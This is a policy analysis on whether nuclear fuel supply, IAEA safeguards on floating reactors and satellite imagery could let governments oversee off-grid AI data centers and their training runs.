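A licensed reactor still needs fuel, and four companies enrich nearly all the uranium that the world's reactors use, so fuel is the most likely chokepoint for a nuclear-powered data center. Whether a government could use that chokepoint depends on how many other sellers the buyer could turn to and how long the reactor could run without new fuel.

### From the mine to the core

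Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that produces most of a reactor's heat. Most reactors need 3 to 5%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Mining companies sell uranium as an oxide, and a conversion plant turns it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, and the plant draws off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. After 10 to 20 stages, the uranium is ready for a fabrication plant, which makes it into ceramic pellets, seals them in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies.

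Suppose a data center needs 1 gigawatt of electricity all year from a reactor that is 33% efficient. The reactor has to produce about 3.03 gigawatts of heat, or 1,106 gigawatt-days a year. If each tonne of fuel yields 50 gigawatt-days, a quantity called burnup, the reactor needs:

1,106 ÷ 50 ≈ 22 tonnes of fuel a year

Enrichment companies sell their work in separative work units (SWU). To make P kilograms of product, a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and leaves T kilograms of depleted uranium, known as tails. The work is:

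SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. With product at 4.95%, tails at 0.25% and natural uranium at 0.711%, each kilogram of product takes 10.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 9.2 kilograms of tails. The values of V are 2.66, 5.96 and 4.87, so one kilogram takes:

2.66 + (9.2 × 5.96) − (10.2 × 4.87) ≈ 7.8 SWU

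The 22 tonnes therefore take about 170,000 SWU. The World Nuclear Association gives a lower figure of 140,000 SWU for a typical reactor of this size, partly because real reactors stop for refueling.

| Step | Main suppliers | World total per year | 1 GW site | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Kazakhstan, Canada, Namibia | 60,200 tonnes mined | 225 tonnes | 0.4% |
| Conversion | Five companies | 62,000 tonnes of capacity | 225 tonnes | 0.4% |
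| Enrichment | Four companies | About 65 million SWU of capacity | 170,000 SWU | 0.3% |
| Fabrication | Plants in over a dozen countries | 14,300 tonnes of capacity | 22 tonnes | 0.2% |

The mining total is for 2024, from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Production by Country*. Kazakhstan mined 39% of it, Canada 24% and Namibia 12%, according to the association's *World Uranium Mining Production*. Conversion supply is tighter than capacity alone suggests. The five companies made only 42,000 tonnes in 2022, when the American plant was idle, according to the association's *Conversion and Deconversion*. The fabrication figure, from the WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, covers fuel for ordinary water-cooled reactors.

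The enrichment total is the combined capacity of the plants listed in *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. In 2025, Russia's Rosatom had a capacity of about 29 million separative work units (SWU), the European company Urenco 17.5 million, China's state nuclear company about 11 million and France's Orano 7.5 million. According to World Nuclear University (2025), these four companies account for more than 95% of production.

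A one-gigawatt site would use a very small share of the world's enrichment capacity, and even a 16-gigawatt training run, the top of the forecast for 2030, would need only about 4%. US reactor operators paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, so a year's enrichment for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $19 million, while its chips and buildings would cost tens of billions. A cut in total supply would raise prices for everyone well before it stopped a rich AI company from buying. To stop that company, suppliers would have to identify it, refuse to sell to it, and make sure nobody resold fuel to it.

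Resale is harder once the uranium is in assemblies, because fabricators make them for particular reactor designs. The Russian power barge Akademik Lomonosov gets its fuel from a single plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, according to World Nuclear News' *Floating nuclear power plant set for first refuelling*. Another company could learn to make this fuel, but not quickly. Westinghouse took more than a decade to become a major supplier to Ukraine's Soviet-designed reactors. This makes the fabricator a tighter chokepoint than the enrichment plant for a Russian barge.

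### HALEU

High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, contains between 5 and 20% uranium-235. It lets designers build smaller cores that run longer between refuelings. By the formula above, a kilogram at 19.75% takes about 41 SWU to produce, five times as much as a kilogram of ordinary fuel.

X-energy's Xe-100, which would power Amazon's Cascade project, needs HALEU. So do TerraPower's Natrium, Oklo's Aurora and many microreactors. Russia's barge reactors use fuel enriched to the same range. But the AP1000s that Fermi America wants in Texas run on ordinary fuel, as do the BWRX-300, South Korea's SMART100 and Last Energy's 20-megawatt reactor. A developer who can't get HALEU can therefore choose another design. In 2023, the Danish barge company Saltfoss, then called Seaborg, switched its reactor to ordinary enrichment levels because it couldn't count on a supply of HALEU.

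For years, Rosatom was the only company selling HALEU commercially. The United States has one small source, a set of 16 centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio, that Centrus Energy runs for the Energy Department. It can make about 900 kilograms a year, according to *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms control experts. X-energy's 80-megawatt Xe-100 reactor gets about 165 gigawatt-days from each tonne, so 900 kilograms a year would keep about two of them running.

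In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to a Centrus subsidiary and General Matter, a new company, to build HALEU capacity. It gave Orano the same amount for ordinary enrichment. Centrus now plans to make 12 tonnes of HALEU a year. It began shipping centrifuges to Ohio in October and expects the first new capacity in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Centrus Begins Shipping Equipment for Ohio Uranium Expansion*. The microreactor company Antares has signed a contract for deliveries that should begin by the end of the decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026). Urenco plans to make up to 27 tonnes a year at Capenhurst, in England, from 2031.

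Until those plants open, the Energy Department has unusual power over advanced reactors in the United States, because it owns the HALEU that Centrus makes under contract to it and chooses which developers get it. The department could plausibly ask a company that wants HALEU for an AI data center to accept terms about computing, as it could with a tenant on its own land. Of the ways to use fuel supply for oversight, this one looks easiest, but the department's power will weaken as commercial supply grows.

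### American dependence on Russia

Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027. The waivers cover roughly 470 tons a year, according to Sputnik's *Russia Remains Top US Uranium Enrichment Supplier Despite Sanctions* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was citing Foreign Policy, but the figure is plausible. At 7.8 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, 470 tonnes of fuel would require about 3.7 million SWU, close to the 3.4 million that American reactor operators bought from Russia in 2025, according to the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA. Russia supplied 26% of the 13 million SWU they bought that year, and the United States supplied only 23%.

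In November 2024, Russia responded to the ban by restricting its own exports to the United States, though it continued to license individual shipments. Despite both governments' restrictions, Russia's share of American purchases rose from 20% in 2024 (according to Power Magazine) to 26% in 2025. Neither government seems to have wanted to accept the consequences of a real cutoff.

That cost should fall over the next decade. Liguid's *US Nuclear Growth at Risk as Enrichment Supply Gap Looms* compares American capacity of 4.3 million SWU with a need for 15.6 million. Urenco's plant in New Mexico has expanded since then and should reach 7.1 million by 2036. Orano has applied to build a 7.4-million-SWU plant in Tennessee. If both projects are completed, the United States could nearly meet its present needs from domestic plants, although European companies would own them.

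### What a supplier can demand

Governments control nuclear fuel exports far more closely than gas exports. An American company needs an NRC license to send reactor fuel abroad, and the buyer's country generally needs a cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement, under the Atomic Energy Act. The buyer's government promises to use the fuel peacefully and accepts IAEA safeguards. It also needs American consent to reprocess the fuel, enrich it further or transfer it to another country. These consent rights apply for as long as the material exists, and the United States can demand the fuel back if the buyer's country tests a nuclear weapon.

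The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include the United States, Russia and China, has agreed on similar guidelines, which aren't legally binding. Since 1992, the group has asked members to supply only countries that put all their nuclear material under safeguards, with an exception for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

Uranium fuel suppliers can control what a buyer does with the fuel long after delivery. Russia supplies highly enriched fuel for China's CFR-600 breeder reactors on terms that bar China from using the resulting plutonium for military purposes, according to Zhang, who writes about Chinese nuclear plants for the IPFM. But no published fuel agreement appears to restrict what a buyer does with the electricity.

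Two governments could agree on such a restriction. A foreign buyer has no right to American fuel, and courts rarely second-guess export decisions based on foreign policy, so Washington would have a stronger legal position when restricting fuel exports than when licensing a reactor at home. It could ask the host country to report large training runs in return for fuel, though the host might then seek better terms from Russia.

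Russia's offers often include taking back the spent fuel. Under a 2005 agreement, Iran must return the spent fuel from its Bushehr reactor to Russia. Rosatom offers a similar service for floating plants, which appeals to countries with nowhere to store nuclear waste. This service also ties the host to Russia for decades. If Russia later refused to collect the fuel, the host would have a serious storage problem, but the reactor could keep powering the data center until the plant's spent-fuel storage was full.

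### How long a refusal takes to work

No supplier can recall fuel from a running reactor, and Russia's barge reactors run for years between refuelings.

| Reactor | Time between refuelings | 100-day training runs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov | Up to 3.5 years | 12 |
| Baimskaya barges | About 5 years | 18 |
| Rosatom's export barge | About 10 years | 36 |

A refusal to supply fuel halfway through the refueling cycle would leave the export barge with about five years of power. Spare fuel or running the reactors below full output would extend that. A developer of leading models would want new chips long before the fuel ran out, so the refusal would take effect too late to stop a particular training run.

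A supplier has far more power before the first delivery. A reactor without its first core produces nothing, however much its owner has spent, and a large reactor's first core contains several times as much fuel as an annual reload. This is the best argument for treating fuel as a chokepoint. But the supplier would have to decide whether to withhold the fuel years before anyone knew which models the data center would train. If Rosatom sold both the barge and its fuel, withholding the first core would also mean canceling its own sale.

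Past refusals to supply reactor fuel have had mixed results. The United States built two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress barred fuel exports to countries that didn't accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. In 1982, the United States agreed to let France take over the supply, and China and Russia later sold India fuel too. The refusal caused years of diplomatic trouble but did not close Tarapur.

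Even a reactor's first core can come from a supplier other than the one originally contracted. When the United States withheld the enriched uranium it had contracted to provide for the Koeberg reactors near Cape Town, South Africa bought enriched uranium in Europe through brokers, and a French company made the fuel assemblies. The first reactor started in 1984.

Withholding fuel worked better against Iran. Russia was the only practical source of fuel for the Bushehr reactor, so Iran had no way around the delay when Russia held back the first delivery for months in 2007, blaming late payments. Iran had also bought a share in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, but got little benefit from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have since cited the Eurodif experience as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

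Governments have also created fuel reserves for countries whose supply is cut off for political reasons. The WISE Uranium Project lists 120 tonnes in a fuel bank at Angarsk, in Siberia, and 90 tonnes at Ust-Kamenogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Either bank could fuel the gigawatt reactor for a few years. A country that complied with its safeguards obligations but lost its fuel supply because of a dispute over AI would have a good claim to these reserves. The banks don't hold HALEU, however, so they couldn't refuel Russia's barges.

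### Who can refuse fuel, and to whom

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France have about 38% of the world's enrichment capacity on their territory. Acting together, they could hinder a company that wanted a Western reactor, especially one that needed HALEU. They couldn't deny fuel to a country on good terms with Russia or China, which together have about 61% of capacity. Rosatom has the most leverage over floating plants, because it makes the only ones in operation and fabricates their fuel. The Russian government has shown little interest in using that leverage to restrain AI.

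Foreign suppliers cannot cut off the fuel supply of a country that can enrich enough uranium for its own reactors. Russia clearly has that capacity, and China is close. China's capacity should reach about 14.4 million separative work units (SWU) by 2027, which Zhang estimates is enough for 110 gigawatts of reactors. However, China still bought a record amount of enriched uranium from Russia in 2025, according to the environmental group Bellona.

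Some smaller enrichment programs could in theory supply a single data center. Brazil's 50,000 to 60,000 SWU a year would support about 300 megawatts on the assumptions used above, and Pakistan's known capacity would support about 200. But Brazil needs its output for existing power plants, and Pakistan's capacity is military. Japan also has a plant, but it has produced no enriched uranium since 2019. A country can also avoid enrichment by using a heavy-water reactor such as Canada's Candu, which runs on natural uranium, though no one has installed one on a barge.

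Most off-grid data centers will not need reactor fuel in the next few years. Gas turbines, wind platforms and wave-powered vessels use no uranium, and a developer whose reactor fuel is late can keep running on gas, as Fermi America plans to do until its first reactor is ready.

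## IAEA safeguards on floating reactors

Suppliers lose most of their control over reactor fuel once it is in the core. From then on, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may track the fuel, depending on which country is responsible for the reactor. IAEA inspectors already visit nuclear plants in dozens of countries, so they may seem well placed to monitor a data center that runs on a floating reactor.

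### How safeguards work

A country with a full safeguards agreement must tell the IAEA about a new reactor as soon as it decides to build one. It sends design information, including the plant's layout, the route the fuel will take and the operator's method of counting it. Inspectors visit during construction to check that the plant matches the drawings, and they choose the points where they will later measure or watch the fuel.

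Once fuel arrives, the operator records everything that enters or leaves the plant, and the government reports the figures to the IAEA. Reactor fuel is easier to account for than uranium powder or gas because it comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Inspectors compare the government's reports with the operator's records and can check the fuel itself with radiation detectors.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The cameras take single frames instead of continuous video, so they can run for a long time before anyone has to change the storage. An electronic seal records when someone opens it and can alert the IAEA remotely. Prosyanov, Lats and colleagues (2025), who work for Rosatom and its reactor designer, describe these devices in a paper on how the agency could monitor Russia's floating plants. They point out that a seal can only show that someone has been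 at the fuel, not keep them away from it.

If fuel seems to be missing, the IAEA first asks the government to explain. When inspectors conclude that a country has broken its agreement, the director general tells the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can call on the country to remedy the breach, and under the IAEA's statute it must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions unless the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France vetoes them. This process can take years. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002.

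### The uranium in a floating reactor

The IAEA plans its inspections around two measures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. The timeliness goal is how soon the IAEA aims to detect a diversion. It is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

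The Akademik Lomonosov has two KLT-40S reactors. According to *KLT-40S* (2013), a design description, each core contains 1,273 kilograms of uranium with an average enrichment of 14.1%:

1,273 × 0.141 ≈ 179 kilograms of uranium-235

179 ÷ 75 ≈ 2.4 significant quantities

The two cores together contain 4.8 significant quantities. Sources disagree about the enrichment. In *Isolated Criticality*, Young expected 19.7% for the first plant, which would raise the figure to about 3.3 per core.

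A thief would have to take 51 of the 121 assemblies in a core to get one significant quantity, and an inspector would be very unlikely to overlook the loss of that many. The thief would also need a secret enrichment plant, but it could be fairly small because, by the formula in the previous section, uranium at 14.1% has already had about 90% of the enrichment work that weapons-grade uranium needs.

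The fuel becomes more sensitive as the reactor runs because some of the uranium turns into plutonium. In Williams and Osborn (2020), *System Studies for Global Nuclear Assurance and Security (GNAS)*, a study from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, about 1% of the uranium by weight became plutonium over three years, though the study assumed a much heavier core than the design description gives. At the same rate, 1,273 kilograms of uranium would produce about 12.5 kilograms of plutonium, or one and a half significant quantities. Extracting it would take a reprocessing plant, but the IAEA's timeliness goal would still shorten from a year to three months.

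### Three kinds of agreement

Whether the IAEA may inspect any of this depends on the country's agreement.

| Agreement | Countries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France | Facilities that the country offers and the IAEA selects |
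| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Particular facilities, equipment or material |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and requires its other members to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Many of them have also signed an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. If one of them built and fueled a floating reactor entirely by itself, it would not have to place the reactor under safeguards, but a foreign supplier would have to require safeguards on an imported one. *Legal and Institutional Issues of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2013 IAEA study, concludes that safeguards obligations for a plant that stays in the country that built it are the same as for a reactor on land.

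Russia therefore doesn't have to let inspectors aboard the Akademik Lomonosov at Pevek. *International Legal Regulations of Floating Nuclear Power Plants* (Lysenko, Bedenko and Dalnoki-Veress, 2019) explains that Russia had offered the IAEA a list that included all its nuclear power plants at the time, but the IAEA decides which of them to inspect. The IAEA selected a uranium enrichment center at Angarsk, which Russia added to the list in 2010. The paper suggests adding the Akademik Lomonosov as well, so that both sides could rehearse the inspection of an export barge and reassure possible buyers. That would be a sensible test, but Russia would be doing it voluntarily.

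The United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, are both nuclear-weapon states, so neither has to accept inspection of a reactor that powers a data center at home. The IAEA could in principle select Fermi America's planned reactors in Texas for inspection, but it has little reason to use scarce inspectors to look for secret weapons production in a country that openly has thousands of nuclear weapons.

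### A Russian barge in someone else's waters

The standard comprehensive agreement covers peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". On land, territory, jurisdiction and control usually belong to the same government, but at sea they can belong to different governments. For example, Rosatom could own and crew a Russian-flagged reactor barge that supplies a data center in Indonesia, which has a comprehensive agreement.

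While the barge is in Indonesia's territorial sea, it is in Indonesian territory, even though Russia owns the fuel. According to the 2013 IAEA study, the host should inform the agency as soon as it decides to import such a plant. The host must also give advance notice of any import above one "effective kilogram", which is the weight of enriched uranium in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A single KLT-40S core comes to about 25 effective kilograms, so this duty would clearly apply.

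If Rosatom moored the barge 100 miles out, in Indonesia's exclusive economic zone (EEZ), it would be outside Indonesia's territory, so Indonesia's safeguards agreement would have to apply through jurisdiction. Fialkoff argues that a fixed reactor there is an installation under the law of the sea, which would give Indonesia that jurisdiction. But if the barge counts as a ship, Indonesia could say that Russia has jurisdiction. Russia could then cite its voluntary agreement, and no government would have to admit an inspector.

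When this problem came up at an IAEA symposium on floating reactors in November 2023, a representative of the agency's legal office said that a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must inform the IAEA if it operates a plant in its territorial waters or in the contiguous zone, the next 12 miles out. For the exclusive economic zone, the representative said, "it's for the State to decide", taking the law of the sea into account. This is reasonable as a statement about treaties, since the IAEA can't draw a country's maritime boundaries, but it is a weak safeguards rule because the government that decides may prefer not to have inspectors.

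Export rules close part of this gap. The NPT forbids Russia from providing a reactor or its fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the fuel is under safeguards. Rosatom could argue that it had provided only electricity, or only computing if the servers were also on the barge. Prosyanov and colleagues write that Rosatom's business model involves no transfer of nuclear material to the host, but they still plan for IAEA seals on the export barge, so Rosatom doesn't appear to be using this argument to avoid inspection.

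On the high seas, no state can claim jurisdiction based on territory. If a barge's flag, owner and crew are all Russian, the only agreement that clearly applies is Russia's voluntary safeguards agreement. The same would be true of an American or Chinese barge and its own country's agreement. A flag of convenience could bring more inspection. If Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands registered a reactor barge as a ship, it would be under that state's jurisdiction, and the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement would require it to declare the fuel. However, these governments have very little experience with reactors and would probably depend on the owner for the figures.

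Fialkoff notes that the IAEA hasn't said whether territory, jurisdiction or control takes priority. That may matter less than he suggests, because a non-weapon state seems to be bound if any one of the three applies. Two states could then both owe the IAEA reports on the same core, but the fuel would still be monitored. The serious gap appears when the only state with a clear duty is a weapon state, or when a non-weapon state can plausibly deny that the barge is its responsibility.

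In *International transfer and operation of floating nuclear power plants*, Dimech, Tepper and colleagues (2024) of Australia's safeguards office warn that a non-nuclear-weapon state could face complex reporting duties under its comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol. Any treaties with the countries that supplied its nuclear material would impose further requirements, and a barge that visited several countries could multiply the paperwork. The officials see no single simple solution and urge governments to talk to the IAEA "early and often".

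### Checking a core that is already closed

An inspector at a land reactor can usually see fresh fuel before the operator loads it. Rosatom plans to fuel the reactor on its export barge in Russia, close it and tow the barge abroad. Inspectors who first saw the reactor in Indonesia would have to trust Russia's account of what was in the core. The fuel could stay there for ten years before going back to Russia.

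Prosyanov and colleagues propose starting verification in the Russian yard. Inspectors would check the markings on the fuel and measure its gamma rays with a hand-held probe. Workers would lower the fuel through an outer hatch into a small room and from there into the reactor compartment. The IAEA would then put electronic and mechanical seals on the compartment's hatches. Because the export barge has no fuel store or refueling equipment, the hatches would be the only place inspectors need to watch. The proposal depends on Russia letting the IAEA into the yard, which its voluntary agreement doesn't automatically require.

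The Akademik Lomonosov would be harder to monitor than the new design because its crew refuels the reactors on board and its stores can hold seven spent cores. Inspectors would have to track fuel assemblies between rooms, as they do at a large plant on land. Rosatom's engineers have an interest in calling the new design easy to safeguard, but the comparison supports them on this point.

On land, the IAEA can often use two independent devices, such as a camera and a seal, so that one still works if the other fails. Prosyanov and colleagues prefer seals alone on the barge, because cameras need the ship's power and somewhere to store their pictures. If a seal broke in a storm or someone cut it, inspectors might have no direct way to check the core until the barge returned to Russia. Neutrino detectors could in theory monitor a reactor through its shielding, but this is still a research idea.

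Moving a floating reactor also makes it harder to safeguard. Williams and Osborn note that an annual report of a facility's location could be badly out of date for a plant that moves. They also describe a more extreme risk, that someone could take the whole vessel and hide it in international waters with its fuel aboard. A non-weapon state might briefly have a working reactor outside inspection. A barge without an engine would move slowly, but existing safeguards assume that a facility stays in place between inspections. In 2020, Williams and Osborn rated international safeguards guidance for floating plants as nonexistent or only just beginning.

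Inspectors could have trouble reaching a floating reactor even if its operator is honest. They would need a boat or a helicopter, good enough weather and the host's cooperation. A plant with spent fuel might require up to four trips a year to meet the three-month goal, though remote monitoring could reduce that. At the 2023 symposium, the IAEA's safeguards department said it expected problems including poor data links at remote sites, fuel loaded before inspection and the need to train inspectors.

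### Proposals and current work

Most proposals try to settle who is responsible before the barge leaves the shipyard. Lysenko and colleagues want the supplier and host to sign an agreement covering all the legal questions, with a separate arrangement for IAEA safeguards. Their proposal could fit with Fialkoff's approach if the agreement confirmed the coastal state's duties instead of shifting them to the supplier.

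Young describes a Russian plan to lease out floating plants with all-Russian crews and take them home for defueling and maintenance, so the host would have no reason to develop its own fuel industry. Some earlier advocates thought this ownership arrangement would solve much of the problem. It does lower the risk that the host will steal fuel, but it also strengthens the claim that the reactor is under Russian control, which makes the legal gap in the EEZ worse.

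The 2013 IAEA study recommends that a nuclear-weapon state building a plant for export share the design early and let inspectors see the reactor before shipment. It also says the host's regulator can't hand over its responsibility for licensing and oversight, even if the supplier runs the plant.

The IAEA began a second study in 2015, this time on reactors that arrive fueled, tested and sealed. It examines cases on land, on the water and underwater, and was in the publication process by June 2024, according to Bychkov and Sayin in *INPRO's activities in transportable nuclear power plants*. In his slides, *IAEA Activities in Transportable Nuclear Power Plants*, Hussam Khartabil of the IAEA expects agreements between governments to cover some of the gaps and pilot projects to provide practical experience. The newer ATLAS program also covers safeguards. The agency has been doing this work in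 one form or another since 2008, but has not yet had an export barge to try it on.

### Could inspectors oversee the computing?

A safeguards inspector checks whether the fuel is still there. If every assembly is in place, the host has met its main obligation, regardless of what model the data center is training. The electricity isn't nuclear material, and the standard agreement doesn't restrict its use.

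Inspectors also have no power to shut down a reactor. They can report a violation, but the Board of Governors can't order a shutdown either. Even if the agreement covered AI, getting from an inspector's report to Security Council sanctions would take far too long to stop a 100-day training run. The two leading AI powers and the only country operating a floating nuclear plant could also veto any sanctions.

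Safeguards could still be a useful source of information. Under a comprehensive agreement, the government has to tell the IAEA that the plant exists, probably years before it starts. The operator's records, which help inspectors work out how much the fuel has changed, show roughly how much heat the reactor has produced. An analyst could use this to estimate the most computing the reactor could have powered. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 kilowatts per chip, a plant like the Akademik Lomonosov, which can generate 70 megawatts of electricity, could run at most about 26,000 chips.

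The additional protocol might reveal a little more because it requires governments to describe each building on a nuclear site and its use. If a reactor and servers shared a barge, the government would probably have to mention the data hall in its declaration. Inspectors might be able to enter the hall to look for undeclared nuclear material, but they would have no reason to examine the chips and no authority to ask for the customer's training logs.

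The IAEA must keep most of this information confidential, so an AI regulator couldn't get it just by asking the agency. But the host government supplies the declarations, so its AI regulator could get them from the country's nuclear authority if domestic law allowed. Foreign governments, which may be the most worried about the data center, would find the declarations harder to get.

Regular visits by inspectors would also be a modest deterrent. A government that had promised other countries not to host large training runs would find it harder to pretend that a barge was idle if inspectors knew its reactor had run at full power all year. The inspectors couldn't publish that information, but the government would know they had it. However, the reactor's output wouldn't show whether the barge was being used for training or inference.

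The strongest argument for safeguards is that they require a responsible state. On the high seas, it may be unclear whom to contact about a barge owned by one company, crewed by another and registered in a third country. If a non-weapon state accepts the reactor under its comprehensive agreement, it must maintain a national system to account for the fuel and deal with the IAEA. Other governments then have an office to contact and a country to press about the data center as well as the reactor. States have no equivalent duty for a gas-fired barge or a fleet of wave-powered vessels.

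That argument doesn't help much with American, Chinese or Russian barges, whose governments are easy to identify but can refuse inspection. A military data center in a non-weapon state could be another exception. The standard agreement lets a state and the IAEA agree to suspend safeguards on fuel while the state uses it for a military purpose other than explosives. Negotiators had submarines in mind, but a reactor that powered only military computers might qualify.

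Governments that wanted to inspect the AI computing could write a separate agreement to cover it, and those inspectors could travel on the same boat as the IAEA's. This would require a different agency or an amended IAEA statute, because the current statute limits the agency's safeguards to atomic energy.

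## Finding large off-grid sites by satellite

Inspectors can only visit a data center they know about. A developer who never applies for a grid connection leaves no interconnection file, and in Southaven xAI ran its first turbines without an air permit application for the public to read. But chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site that uses a gigawatt must release about a gigawatt of heat.

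An off-grid gas site gives off even more heat. The simple-cycle turbines that developers can get fastest turn about 34% of the gas's energy into electricity, so a gigawatt site burns about 2.9 gigawatts of gas. About 1.9 gigawatts leave as heat through the turbine stacks, and the rest leaves through the data center's cooling equipment. If the site used grid power, the stack heat would be released at power plants elsewhere. A developer who leaves the grid avoids some paperwork but roughly triples the heat released at the site and must install rows of turbines in the open.

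### Pictures, heat, radar and exhaust

| Observation | Size of one pixel | Time between passes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical images (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | About 5 days | Cleared land, new buildings |
| Commercial optical images | 30–50 cm | Often daily, if ordered | Cooling units, generators, turbines |
| Landsat thermal images | 100 m | About 8 days | Large sources of heat |
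| HotSat-2 thermal images | 3.5 m | Depends on orders | Which equipment is warm |
| Free radar images (Sentinel-1) | About 20 m | 6 to 12 days | New structures and ships, even through cloud |
| Nitrogen dioxide maps (Sentinel-5P) | About 5 km | Daily | Large fires, power plants, cities |

Optical images are the most useful for finding a data center and estimating its size, but they need daylight and clear skies, and they show only the outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says analysts can identify the main features of a large site at 50 centimeters per pixel.

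Thermal images can show whether the equipment is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), the British company behind HotSat-2, published an image of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, in which some cooling units and transformers were warm and others were not. The site is a bitcoin mine, but an AI data center of the same size could look similar. Other industrial sites also give off steady heat. *FusionNet* (2025) describes using the continuous heat of cement plants to help identify them in Landsat images.

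A radar satellite sends out its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. It combines the echoes of many pulses along its path into one image. Analysts can compare images from repeat passes to find where the ground has changed. This can reveal construction in a cloudy region, but radar can't show what is inside the buildings.

Exhaust is harder to use. By the earlier calculation, a gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines would emit about 4,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or a tenth of that with catalysts. The larger amount might stand out over an empty desert, but probably not next to a city or an oil field. The satellite's pixels are also too large to show which of several neighboring plants produced the exhaust.

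### Epoch AI's inventory

Epoch AI runs the largest public effort to track AI data centers by satellite. Its inventory had 75 sites in August 2026. By December 3 it covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The estimate a year earlier was 15%, as reported in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

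Those percentages aren't detection rates, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and on the United States. It also gets most of its leads from news stories, company announcements and social media. For example, its researchers read in the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then recognized the buildings from an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana.

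The researchers tell a data center from a warehouse by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A permanently off-grid site might have no grid substation, but its turbines would be easy to recognize by their exhaust stacks.

They then estimate the site's power by counting the cooling units and their fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

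The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure.

The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. But the researchers had tuned the model on those same figures, so it may do worse at new sites. Manufacturers' specifications suggest it could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The researchers also have to identify the equipment correctly. They once got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips, have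 no obvious cooling fans outside.

These errors matter less to a government than to an investor. If a rule applied to sites above 100 megawatts, an estimate of 300 would justify a visit even if the true figure were 200.

### Searching without a tip

The Federation of American Scientists considers optical imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings can look generic. It puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Texas covers about 695,000 square kilometers, so imaging the whole state once in detail would cost at least $10 million. A cheaper approach is to look for new clearings in the free Sentinel-2 images and buy detailed images only of those places. Cost is less of a problem for governments with their own satellites, but someone still has to examine the images.

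Software can do some of the searching. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Cooling is much of the reason a 10-megawatt data center is easier to identify by satellite than a 1-megawatt one. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it often needs large cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have any. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket.

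Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. It is also based on data centers with known locations, since a search program can't be scored without them. There doesn't appear to be a published trial in which searchers looked for data centers that were deliberately kept secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw at least 100 megawatts, but they don't rule it out.

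False alarms are a problem too. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a hundred would produce 1,000 false alarms in a search of 100,000 industrial buildings. Some lookalikes, such as cryptocurrency mines, use as much power as an AI site. The US government has identified 137 of these mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average.

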